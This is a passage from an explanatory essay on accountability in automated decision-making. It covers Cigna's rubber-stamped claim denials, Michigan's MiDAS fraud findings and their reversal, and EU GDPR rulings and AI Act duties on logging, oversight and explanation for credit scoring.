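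Any filter that shortens the queue is also a decision point. Nobody sees the cases it lets through, and Anthropic's classifier let through 116 of the dangerous commands. Somebody has to be responsible for the filter's rules and regularly check a sample of the cases it passes.

Requiring reviewers to give a reason before they approve would slow them down and give others something to challenge. For example, the first letter in van Terheyden's appeal called the test medically unnecessary, which left him little to argue with. The second gave a specific reason, the lack of an earlier diagnosis, and anyone could see what was wrong with it. The second doctor still upheld the denial, though, and one case can't show that reasons improve decisions. Software can also fill in the reasons. PxDx letters already listed the codes and the coverage policy behind each denial, all of which could come from the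 matching system. It would be more useful to require reviewers to cite a fact from the patient's file that the software didn't supply.

Planted test cases would let a company measure its own reviewers as Anthropic measured its testers. Cigna could have added fictitious claims that deserved payment to the doctors' batches and counted how many the doctors caught. Twenty would be enough to tell a weak reviewer from a strong one, since a reviewer who catches 13.6% would find about three and one who catches 90% would find about 18. The cases have to resemble real mistakes, or reviewers will learn to spot them and sign off on the rest without checking. Anthropic's study shows that the method can detect inattention, but it didn't test whether people become more careful when they expect test cases.

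A minimum review time would have made Cigna's 1.2-second reviews impossible. It would also have forced the company to confront the cost of staffing them, since 300,000 denials at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours. That may be the main value of a minimum, because it can't ensure that doctors use the time to read the claims.

None of this helps if refusing puts reviewers at a disadvantage. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and ProPublica did not report that their pay depended on the scorecards. But the scorecards counted cleared cases, and a doctor who stopped to read files would have cleared far fewer. A company could count other things, such as how often a reviewer overrules the software and how many decisions fail on appeal. If a doctor never overrules the software in 121,000 cases, either the list is remarkably good or the doctor is not reviewing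 the cases.

Reviewers also need enough information to be able to refuse approval. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims reached them without basic details such as the patient's gender. Without them, a doctor can't make a clinical judgement, however much time the company allows.

### The name on the denial letter

Critics of nominal approval argue that it shifts blame from the people who designed a process to the person at the end of it. ProPublica named three medical directors and reported how many claims each had handled. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx said anonymously that colleagues had worried about a "legal gray zone" before Cigna's lawyers approved the idea. The denial letters carried the doctors' names but not those of the executives or lawyers.

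A developer who approves a coding agent's requests is in a similar position. If the hundredth request of the day deletes a database, the log will record that the developer approved it, but probably not that somebody else designed a tool that requests approval a hundred times a day. Amazon's description of its own outage as "user error" also put the emphasis on the user.

An approval given without review can be worse than none. If software had denied claims on medical grounds with no doctor involved, it would have clearly broken California's rule, and regulators might have acted sooner. A doctor's signature made the same decision look lawful and led patients to believe that someone qualified had considered their case.

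A named reviewer at least gives a patient or a court somewhere to start. Van Terheyden could ask what the doctor who signed his letter knew about him. The names also exposed the workload, because 121,000 denials is an absurd number for one doctor, though not for a computer. People can also object in ways that software can't. Former Cigna doctors told reporters how the system worked, which helped make it public.

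The reply is convincing if the record also names other people. The people who added the nerve test to PxDx's list in 2014 decided in advance to deny more than 17,800 claims a year, by Cigna's estimate, and they acknowledged in their presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience". If the record of each denial included the version of the list, the person who approved the relevant entry and the number of cases the doctor signed that day, a court could divide responsibility according to what each person controlled. The patients' lawsuit already names two Cigna companies as defendants, rather than the doctors who signed the denials.

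## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the link from decisions to outcomes

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to find people guilty of fraud, fine them and claim their tax refunds. In many cases no employee made the decision, whereas a doctor had signed each of Cigna's denials. The state later re-examined 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and reversed about 70% of them.

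The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), applied "logic trees", or fixed if-then rules, that the agency supplied. David Lawson, the federal judge in a later lawsuit, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan).

### From a wage report to a seized tax refund

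Under Michigan law, fraud required an overpayment of benefits caused by an intentional and material misstatement or omission. MiDAS looked for it by comparing benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, the agency then asked employers for weekly figures, but if an employer gave only a total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks of the quarter.

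Judge Batchelder, who dissented, gives an example in the federal appeals court ruling *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw). A woman draws benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. MiDAS treats her as earning $100 in every week of the quarter, so she appears to have worked while claiming benefits in January.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire with two questions. One asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information, and the software ignored a "no". The other asked, "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?" and offered eight answers, none of which was that the claimant had met the requirements. The answer to this question settled the case:

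| Claimant's response | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or somebody else had filed the claim or reported for the claimant | Fraud |
| One of four answers describing a mistake or misunderstanding, such as reporting net instead of gross pay | Repayment, but no fraud |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic path |
| No reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper | Fraud |

Most of the fraud findings that the US Department of Labor later examined came from the last row. The legal definition of fraud depended on whether someone had meant to mislead the agency, which the software could not determine.

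After a finding, MiDAS issued a demand for the benefits, a penalty of two to four times their amount, and interest of 1% a month. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose former employer said she had quit voluntarily, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS requested their tax refunds from the federal and state governments, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

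### Where people and notices dropped out

The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that MiDAS propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the software issue them directly. CSG's version was itself biased toward the software's decisions, since examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with them but not to agree. CSG had also proposed averaging wages and wanted to change a "culture" in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

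Employees still handled some stages of many cases, but they applied the same logic trees as the software, so an examiner who recorded that a claimant had not replied reached the same finding.

MiDAS logged each change in a case's status with an employee's username or the word "batch", which meant that the software had acted. A witness for the agency said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, but the log showed that "batch" had moved her cases from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. However, the log recorded an employee's involvement only if that person edited the file, so someone who read a case and agreed with the software would have left no trace.

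The notices failed in several ways. The questionnaire did not contain the word "fraud". Claimants who had chosen electronic mail got a generic message telling them to check their online account. Because MiDAS searched six years of old claims, many of these people had stopped claiming long before and had little reason to look. Others had moved, and when letters came back as undeliverable, the agency kept using the same address. Michelle Davison gave the agency a new address in December 2014, while living in a homeless shelter. The agency never sent the questionnaire again, and it issued a fraud finding 17 days after she gave the new address.

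People who did receive a finding could call a number for more information, but the state auditor found that the agency had left more than 90% of the calls unanswered.

Claimants sometimes neglected the agency's messages. Cahoo admitted that she regularly deleted its emails, and somebody opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. As in the case of Cigna's doctors, a log can show that someone opened a page but not whether they read it.

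### What the re-examination measured

The state published its results in stages, and the categories changed along the way:

| Review | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, computer decisions | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, cases with staff involvement (partial) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, computer decisions (final) | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, cases referred to an investigator (final) | 22,589 | 44% |

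The 93% comes from a state review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) puts the number of reversals at 20,965. The state review left 31,206 of the 53,633 flagged cases unexamined. The 44% applies only to the 22,589 cases in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). For computer decisions, 85% is the better figure because it covers more cases.

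The error rate was 85% for the computer's cases and 44% for cases with staff involvement, but the two groups differed to begin with, so these figures don't show that human review halved the error rate. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Many of the computer's cases concerned people who had never replied, and the reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply, so the reversal rate for the computer's cases would have been high whoever had made the original decisions.

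The reasons for reversal in the other group are also weak evidence of how well employees judged. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of those reversals to averaged wages, a practice that the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reversals for all other reasons made up only about 13% of the cases reviewed by then. So most of the errors came from a rule that employees and software shared, and involving a person did not remove it.

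Even the line between the groups is uncertain. The computer had resolved 64% of the cases, according to the August 2017 figures. Yet the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have come from "auto-adjudication", as the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit used the term. A case that an employee opened and the software closed could be counted in either group.

A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. According to the state, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. In those cases, the accusation and the penalty were wrong, but the request for repayment may have been right.

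### Records that would have shown the pattern

Evidence of a problem existed long before the re-examination. Judges upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings, compared with 21% of the agency's other appealed decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog of all appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, four months before the agency switched off automatic fraud findings.

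Each successful appeal corrected one case, but somebody had to notice that the reversals had a common cause before the rule could be corrected. An outcome-linked audit trail is meant to make a common cause easy to notice. The second fraud finding against Khadija Cole shows what such a trail would need to contain. MiDAS recorded that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks, which strongly suggests that her wages had been averaged.

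| Part of the record | Entry for Cole's case | What a search could find |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | One number on the finding, the notices, the debt and any appeal | Everything that followed from the decision |
| Inputs | The employer's wage report, marked as weekly or quarterly | Findings based on estimated wages |
| Rule version | The averaging rule and the rule that no reply means fraud, with the approver of each | Every finding under the same rules |
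| Notice | An email and an online questionnaire on 12 February 2015, and whether anyone opened them | Findings against people who may never have known |
| Appeal | None | Groups of claimants who rarely appeal |
| Result | A later admission of fraud, made during bankruptcy | Reversals and settlements, with reasons |
| Sibling cases | Other findings that used the same rules and kind of input | Cases that need the same correction |

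Michigan's records made it hard to link the decisions in a case. The notice about the overpayment and the notice about fraud had the same title and form number, did not refer to each other and often carried different case numbers. Appeals were in a separate system at the state's hearing office. The input data was also in doubt, as Government Technology reported that officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem with importing old claims from a 30-year-old mainframe. If MiDAS had stored the source of each figure, officials could have checked for such a problem.

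The row for sibling cases limits harm the most. Once a judge reverses a finding because it relied on an average of the employer's wages, software can list every other finding based on averaged wages, and the agency can suspend collection on all of them while it investigates. This search depends on the input and rule fields, because a record containing only "fraud, no reply" would not show which findings used averaged wages.

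The correction also has to reach the people who collect the money. Debra Singleton, who led the unit that collected overpayments, had no power to stop collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Callers who disputed a finding had to hang up and call customer service. In January 2017 the agency went to court to stop Cahoo's bankruptcy from cancelling her debt, and about a month later it overturned the finding that had created the debt.

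### Sixty random checks

An agency doesn't have to wait for appeals. It can pick decisions at random and investigate them again from the beginning. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n random checks include no wrong decision is

(1 − p)^n

With 5% of decisions wrong and 60 checks, that is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A reviewer who can recognise errors would therefore find at least one more than 95% of the time. The number of checks needed falls quickly as the error rate rises:

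| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that 60 checks include no error | Checks needed for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 44% | Almost zero | 6 |
| 85% | Almost zero | 2 |

At the error rates Michigan later found, a handful of random checks in the first month would almost certainly have exposed the problem. The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so 60 checks work about as well for 50,000 findings as for 5,000. At two hours each, 60 checks would take one examiner three weeks, while re-examining 62,784 cases would take the same examiner more than 60 years.

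The arithmetic assumes that the checker recognises every error they see. A checker who misses half of them would detect errors in only 2.5% of cases on average, and the chance of finding none in 60 cases rises to 22%. In Michigan, a checker who applied the logic trees again would have found no errors, however many cases they checked, because the software had followed the trees correctly. A useful check would have required phoning the claimant and getting weekly wages from the employer.

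Checking 60 cases works better for detecting a problem than for measuring the error rate. Three errors in 60 suggest a rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 14%. A single sample can also miss a fault in a rarely used rule. If one branch of a logic tree handles 2% of the cases, there is a 30% chance that none of the 60 will come from it, so it is safer to sample each branch separately.

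### Why outcomes can mislead

Random checks are necessary because the outcomes that reach an agency unprompted are a poor sample. People had appealed 4,955 of the fraud findings to a conclusion, about 7% of the total, and nobody had appealed the other 62,784. An agency that counted unappealed findings as correct would have put its error rate at about 7% even if every appeal had succeeded, but about 70% of the unappealed findings turned out to be wrong.

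People who appeal differ from those who don't because they have received and understood the notice, and they may have stronger cases. Judges also hear facts that the agency didn't have. They did not uphold 92% of the appealed fraud findings, which was a good reason to investigate, but the same rate might not have applied to findings that weren't appealed.

Harm can take years to appear. Davison learned of her finding about 18 months afterwards, when the government withheld her tax refund. Mendyk says she learned of hers in 2017, more than three years after it was made, when she applied for benefits again. If an agency made 1,000 wrong findings a month and judges took a year to reverse each one, its reports would show no reversals for the first year. Grouping results by the month of the decision, and marking recent months as incomplete, would keep readers from taking the lack of reversals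 as evidence that the findings were right. The record also has to last as long as the consequences do, which may be longer than the law requires a company to keep its logs.

Some wrong decisions leave no outcome to check. A bank's records show which borrowers defaulted, but they can't show which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. One remedy is to lend to a small random share of the applicants just below the approval threshold and see how many repay. This costs money, and the log should record that these applicants were chosen at random so that a later reviewer doesn't mistake the loans for errors.

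A sound decision can also have a bad outcome. If a bank lends to 100 people and correctly judges that each has a 5% risk of default, about five will still default. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement followed new information from the claimant, so the original examiner may have decided reasonably on what was in the file, or may have failed to ask for more. A reviewer can tell which happened only if the record preserves the evidence available on the day of the decision and any attempts to obtain more.

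Outcomes that look good deserve the same suspicion. Cole and Mendyk both signed agreements admitting fraud while they were going through bankruptcy, but Mendyk later testified that she had reported a wrong amount by mistake. In a database that stored only "admitted", both findings would look correct. Money was an even worse guide, because the state fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that growth could easily have been mistaken for success against fraud.

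### Who paid and who answered

A group of claimants sued state officials in federal court in April 2015, in *Zynda v. Arwood*. That August, after employees warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director of the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, had the automatic findings switched off. The case was settled in February 2017. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain weekly wage figures and delay collection during appeals. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies.

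The re-examination led to $20.8 million in refunds, but compensation for the harm took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants argued that the agency had violated their right to due process under the state constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could in most circumstances seek money from the state for such violations (ACLU of Michigan, *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*). The legislature set aside $20 million for a settlement (MIRS News, *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit*, 2022). In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped, a state court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). It averaged less than $7,000 per person and came from public funds.

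Claimants had less success against individuals. Cahoo, Mendyk, Cole, Davison and a fifth claimant sued 19 agency employees and three contractors, including CSG and FAST Enterprises, which had built the software. In December 2020 Lawson refused to let them represent the roughly 67,000 people whose cases had gone through MiDAS, because the system had harmed people in different ways and some may have known about the accusations.

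In June 2023 the appeals court gave Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had led the agency's policy group, immunity from the suit. The majority called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but reasoned that these claimants had received some form of notice and could have appealed before the state took any money, and that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. Batchelder would have let a jury decide. The claims against CSG and FAST were still pending. FAST argued that it had only built what the agency ordered, and CSG argued that it had no power to set policy.

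The state removed Moffett-Massey from her post in January 2017 and moved her to "special projects", according to the Associated Press (2017). Her name had appeared on the questionnaires and the fraud findings under the words "authorized by", but she denied approving the forms. Geskey testified that he had repeatedly advised against the logic trees for fraud. Lawson could not tell from the evidence whether he had given that advice to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. A dated record of the advice, who rejected it and why would have resolved this, but MiDAS logged only what happened to claimants' cases.

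## Credit scoring in European law

In Michigan, one agency both made the fraud findings and demanded the money, but a European bank may refuse a loan based on a score calculated by another company. Each company can then send a dissatisfied applicant to the other. The EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, has closed much of this gap in accountability with two rulings on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's AI Act adds duties on logging, human oversight and explanation, but these apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027.

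### A refusal based on another company's score

SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies banks and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. Its scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA calculates them statistically, not with a language model, by assigning each person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the group did.

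The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned an applicant, OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

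A process model of such a loan would seem to agree with SCHUFA:

| Step | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Apply for a loan | Applicant |
| Request a score | Bank |
| Calculate the score | Agency |
| Compare the score with a minimum, then grant or refuse the loan | Bank |

The decision point is in the bank's part of the diagram. This matters because Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If the agency only prepares the bank's decision, Article 22 doesn't cover the credit score.

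The court rejected that reading and held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on applicants was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

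The court was also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score. The bank couldn't explain it either, since it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at it.

The same reasoning applies to IBM's loan process, where the gateway only compares a previously calculated score with a threshold. A bank that refuses nearly everyone below a fixed score has left the judgement to whoever calculates the score.

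The GDPR prohibits a score that counts as an automated decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their own view and contest the result. The German court doubted that Germany's data protection act authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the act regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German court and didn't rule on whether OQ's score was accurate.

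It also didn't say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Suppose 1,000 applicants with low scores apply to each of two banks. One bank refuses 980 of them. The other asks for payslips, looks at each case and refuses 600. The agency's score would almost certainly count as a decision at the first bank, but it might not at the second. The evidence is in the banks' records, so the agency can't work out its legal position from its own logs. A bank that claims to judge independently should log each case in which its staff departed from the score and record the reason. A loan officer's name on every refusal would prove little, as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews showed.

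### What a company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU dealt with what a person who has been scored can find out. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested her credit standing was very good. The company told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

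An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The ruling was final and the company had supplied no further information, but Vienna's city authority declined to enforce it. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert said that CK needed the data used, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data would receive the same value. That court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved".

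The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data. The explanation has to be short and understandable, and she must be able to tell which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because few people could use either to challenge the result. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the outcome.

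A small example shows the difference. Suppose an agency scores three factors from 0 to 1 and combines them like this:

score = 0.5 × payment record + 0.3 × low debt + 0.2 × length of credit history

An applicant with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.53. If the bank's minimum is 0.60, she is 0.07 short:

| Factor | Weight | Her value | Value that would have reached 0.60, with the others unchanged |
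|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Low debt | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Length of credit history | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Most applicants cannot interpret the scoring formula or a value of 0.74. But if the agency can explain that one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval, an applicant can check whether the missed payments on her record were really hers.

That sentence requires information from two companies. The agency has the formula and her data, but the bank chose the minimum of 0.60. The agency alone can explain how her score would have changed, but not whether the bank would then have lent to her. It can repeat the calculation only if it has kept the version of the formula it used and her data as it stood that day.

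An accurate explanation can still describe an unfair rule. If an agency gives people lower scores for living in a certain street, it could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have scored higher at another address. She would then at least have something specific to object to.

The words "actually applied" matter in CK's case because the company may have rated her as a bad risk in one calculation and then shown her a good result from another. If it did, it must explain the difference. A log should therefore link each explanation to the calculation the lender relied on.

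A company can't avoid explaining a credit score by calling its method a trade secret. It must hand the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice found this incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

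An agency therefore needs a short explanation for the applicant and a full technical record for the authority or court. The arrangement also depends on whether the authority can check a formula, and the court in Vienna needed an expert even to list the information it wanted.

### Duties of providers and deployers under the AI Act

The GDPR applies to automated decisions however simple the software is. The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, which excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. A system like Michigan's might therefore fall outside the Act. Annex III of the Act lists scoring individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of credit scoring that denies someone a loan.

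The Act divides the duties between two roles. The provider develops a system, or has somebody develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in its work:

| Articles | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| 12: logging | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | – |
| 14 and 26: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
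| 19 and 26: keeping logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 86: explanation | – | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, so a bank could comply by having one loan officer review each refusal. Because the article doesn't set a minimum review time or a maximum caseload, the bank could perhaps comply even if that officer had a thousand refusals to review.

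The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 applies unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A bank subject to the EU's financial rules on internal governance keeps the logs with the documents those rules require. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and to tell people when it is used to make, or help make, decisions about them.

Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. The right covers decisions the deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. So it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final choice, whereas the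 GDPR's rule on purely automated decisions might not. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

These roles are clear if a bank runs the scoring software itself, which makes it the deployer. They are less clear if the bank buys a score from an agency. The agency built and runs the system, so it may be both provider and deployer, while the bank arguably doesn't use the system. Article 86 concerns decisions taken by the deployer. If the bank isn't a deployer and the agency didn't refuse the loan, the applicant might have nobody to ask for an explanation under this article. A court could solve this by treating the score as the decision, as the SCHUFA judgment did, but the Court of Justice has not yet had to settle the question.

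### A log without a list of fields

The basic logging rule, given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the recorded events must help to identify situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. None of these purposes is to help a person dispute an individual decision, though a log that serves them might also do that.

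The Act has a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, quoted in the guide *Article 12 record keeping*. Comparable fields for credit scoring are easy to imagine, but the Act doesn't name them:

| Required for remote biometric identification | Comparable field for a credit score |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Time of the calculation |
| Reference database searched | Source of the credit data and version of the formula |
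| Input data that led to a match | The applicant's data that went into the score |
| People who verified the result | Loan officer who reviewed the refusal |

An agency could log only a time, a request number and a score, and argue that this is enough. Nobody could then recalculate the score, so whether it followed the agency's own formula would be what Nian and colleagues call undecidable. A regulator might reject such a log, because Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the agency would have to guess what the regulator considers appropriate.

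Article 12 also doesn't require a case number shared by the agency and the bank, a record of the bank's minimum score or of what happened afterwards, or a tamper-evident format. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* guide suggests recording inputs, outputs, times and the changes users make. These records would cover much of what an applicant needs, but the guide isn't legally binding.

### December 2027 and the unfinished standards

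The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III. It did not change the wording of the Act's Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 or 86.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Act applies in general |
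| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on how providers should monitor released systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk classification and the duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 apply to credit scoring |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and the amending regulation didn't postpone that chapter. But applicants will probably have to wait until December 2027 to use it, because it gives rights only against deployers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk don't apply until then.

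If a scoring system is already on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the AI Act applies to its provider and deployers only after a significant change in its design. A private lender could therefore use an unchanged system for years without the Act's duties, including the duty to explain under Article 86. The Act contains no definition of a significant change, so it is unclear whether recalculating the formula's weights every year would count. To check, an authority would need a history of the system's versions, but an exempt system doesn't have to produce the logs that might contain one. The GDPR is unaffected, so the two court rulings apply to both old and new systems.

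One reason for the delay was the lack of standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so standards are the obvious place for the missing list of log fields. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026) that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards.

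Two drafts in progress in 2025 deal directly with logs. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies can use a draft as a guide, but following one doesn't give them the legal presumption. Raposo also objects that the standards have to work across sectors as different as healthcare and education. A logging standard for all of them may well again leave providers to choose which fields to log for credit scoring.

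*First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli's commentary on the original proposal for the delay, argues that people blame the standards too much. The standards are voluntary, and a provider can show compliance in other ways. But the law can't work without national authorities to enforce it, and many member states were late in setting these up. The final regulation gives both the standards and the late authorities as reasons for the delay.

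Logs have to support monitoring, but the Commission's guidance on monitoring is due only three months before the rules apply in December. An agency that waits for the guidance before designing its log could easily miss that date.

### Records that expire before the complaint

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, companies may keep data that identifies a person only for as long as its purpose requires, and they must be able to show that they handled it lawfully. An agency that deletes an applicant's data early may be unable to prove that it treated the applicant properly, but one that keeps everything may break the storage limit. The AI Act's six-month retention period is a minimum, so it doesn't determine when the agency should delete the data.

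Suppose the agency and the bank both delete their logs as soon as the minimum period ends:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The agency calculates a low score and the bank refuses a loan |
| 10 July 2028 | Both companies delete their logs of the case |
| 3 October 2028 | Another lender refuses the applicant, who discovers a stranger's unpaid bill in the agency's file |
| 20 October 2028 | The applicant asks for an explanation of the January refusal |

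The agency can correct the file in October, but nobody can tell whether the bill affected the January score. If the applicant borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate in the meantime, they will struggle to prove that the error caused the extra cost. The deletion can also hurt the agency, which may be unable to show that the bill entered the file only in March. In Germany, most ordinary claims expire three years after the end of the year in which the claimant learned of the facts. This applicant could sue until the end of 2031, almost three and a half years after the records disappeared.

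Real disputes have lasted even longer. OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. By then SCHUFA said it had erased the disputed score, and argued that the court therefore didn't need to answer the German court's questions. CK won her ruling in October 2019, but in February 2025 the courts were still deciding what information the company had to give her.

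An applicant's own request can also destroy the evidence, since people who find incorrect data naturally want the company to delete it. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person can instead ask the company to restrict the data, so that the company stores it for a legal claim but stops using it for other purposes. A company can also refuse to erase data that it needs for such a claim. But Article 18 helps only people who know about the problem before the company erases the data.

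Keeping every record for a decade would create other dangers. A file of refused applicants, with their debts and incomes, would be valuable to thieves and tempting for a marketing department, and most of the people in it will never complain. A better approach is to set a different period for each part of the record:

| Part of the record | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the formula, the bank's minimum scores and who approved them | As long as anyone might bring a claim, since this contains little personal data |
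| The applicant's data, score and result | Until ordinary claims expire, with access only for complaints and audits |
| Payslips and other documents | A short period, once staff have checked the figures taken from them |
| Anything involved in a dispute | Until the dispute ends |

The company would still have to justify these periods, and an authority might find three years too long for a small phone contract. But the company can't repeat the calculation if it keeps the formula and deletes the applicant's data, so the conflict is hardest to avoid for that data.

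Deletion also interferes with tamper-evident records. If a company deletes an entry from a hash chain like the one in Aegis, nobody can fully verify the chain any more. One solution is to hash each entry separately, together with a random number:

c_i = H(r_i ‖ e_i) and h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ c_i)

Here e_i is the entry, r_i the random number, c_i their combined hash and h_i the link in the chain. When the storage period ends, the company deletes e_i and r_i but keeps c_i, so the chain can still be checked. If the hash didn't include the random number, an outsider could recover some entries by guessing. For example, if an entry held only a score from 0 to 100, the outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The remaining chain proves that a record existed at that point, but the record's content is gone, so the chain wouldn't help the applicant in October.

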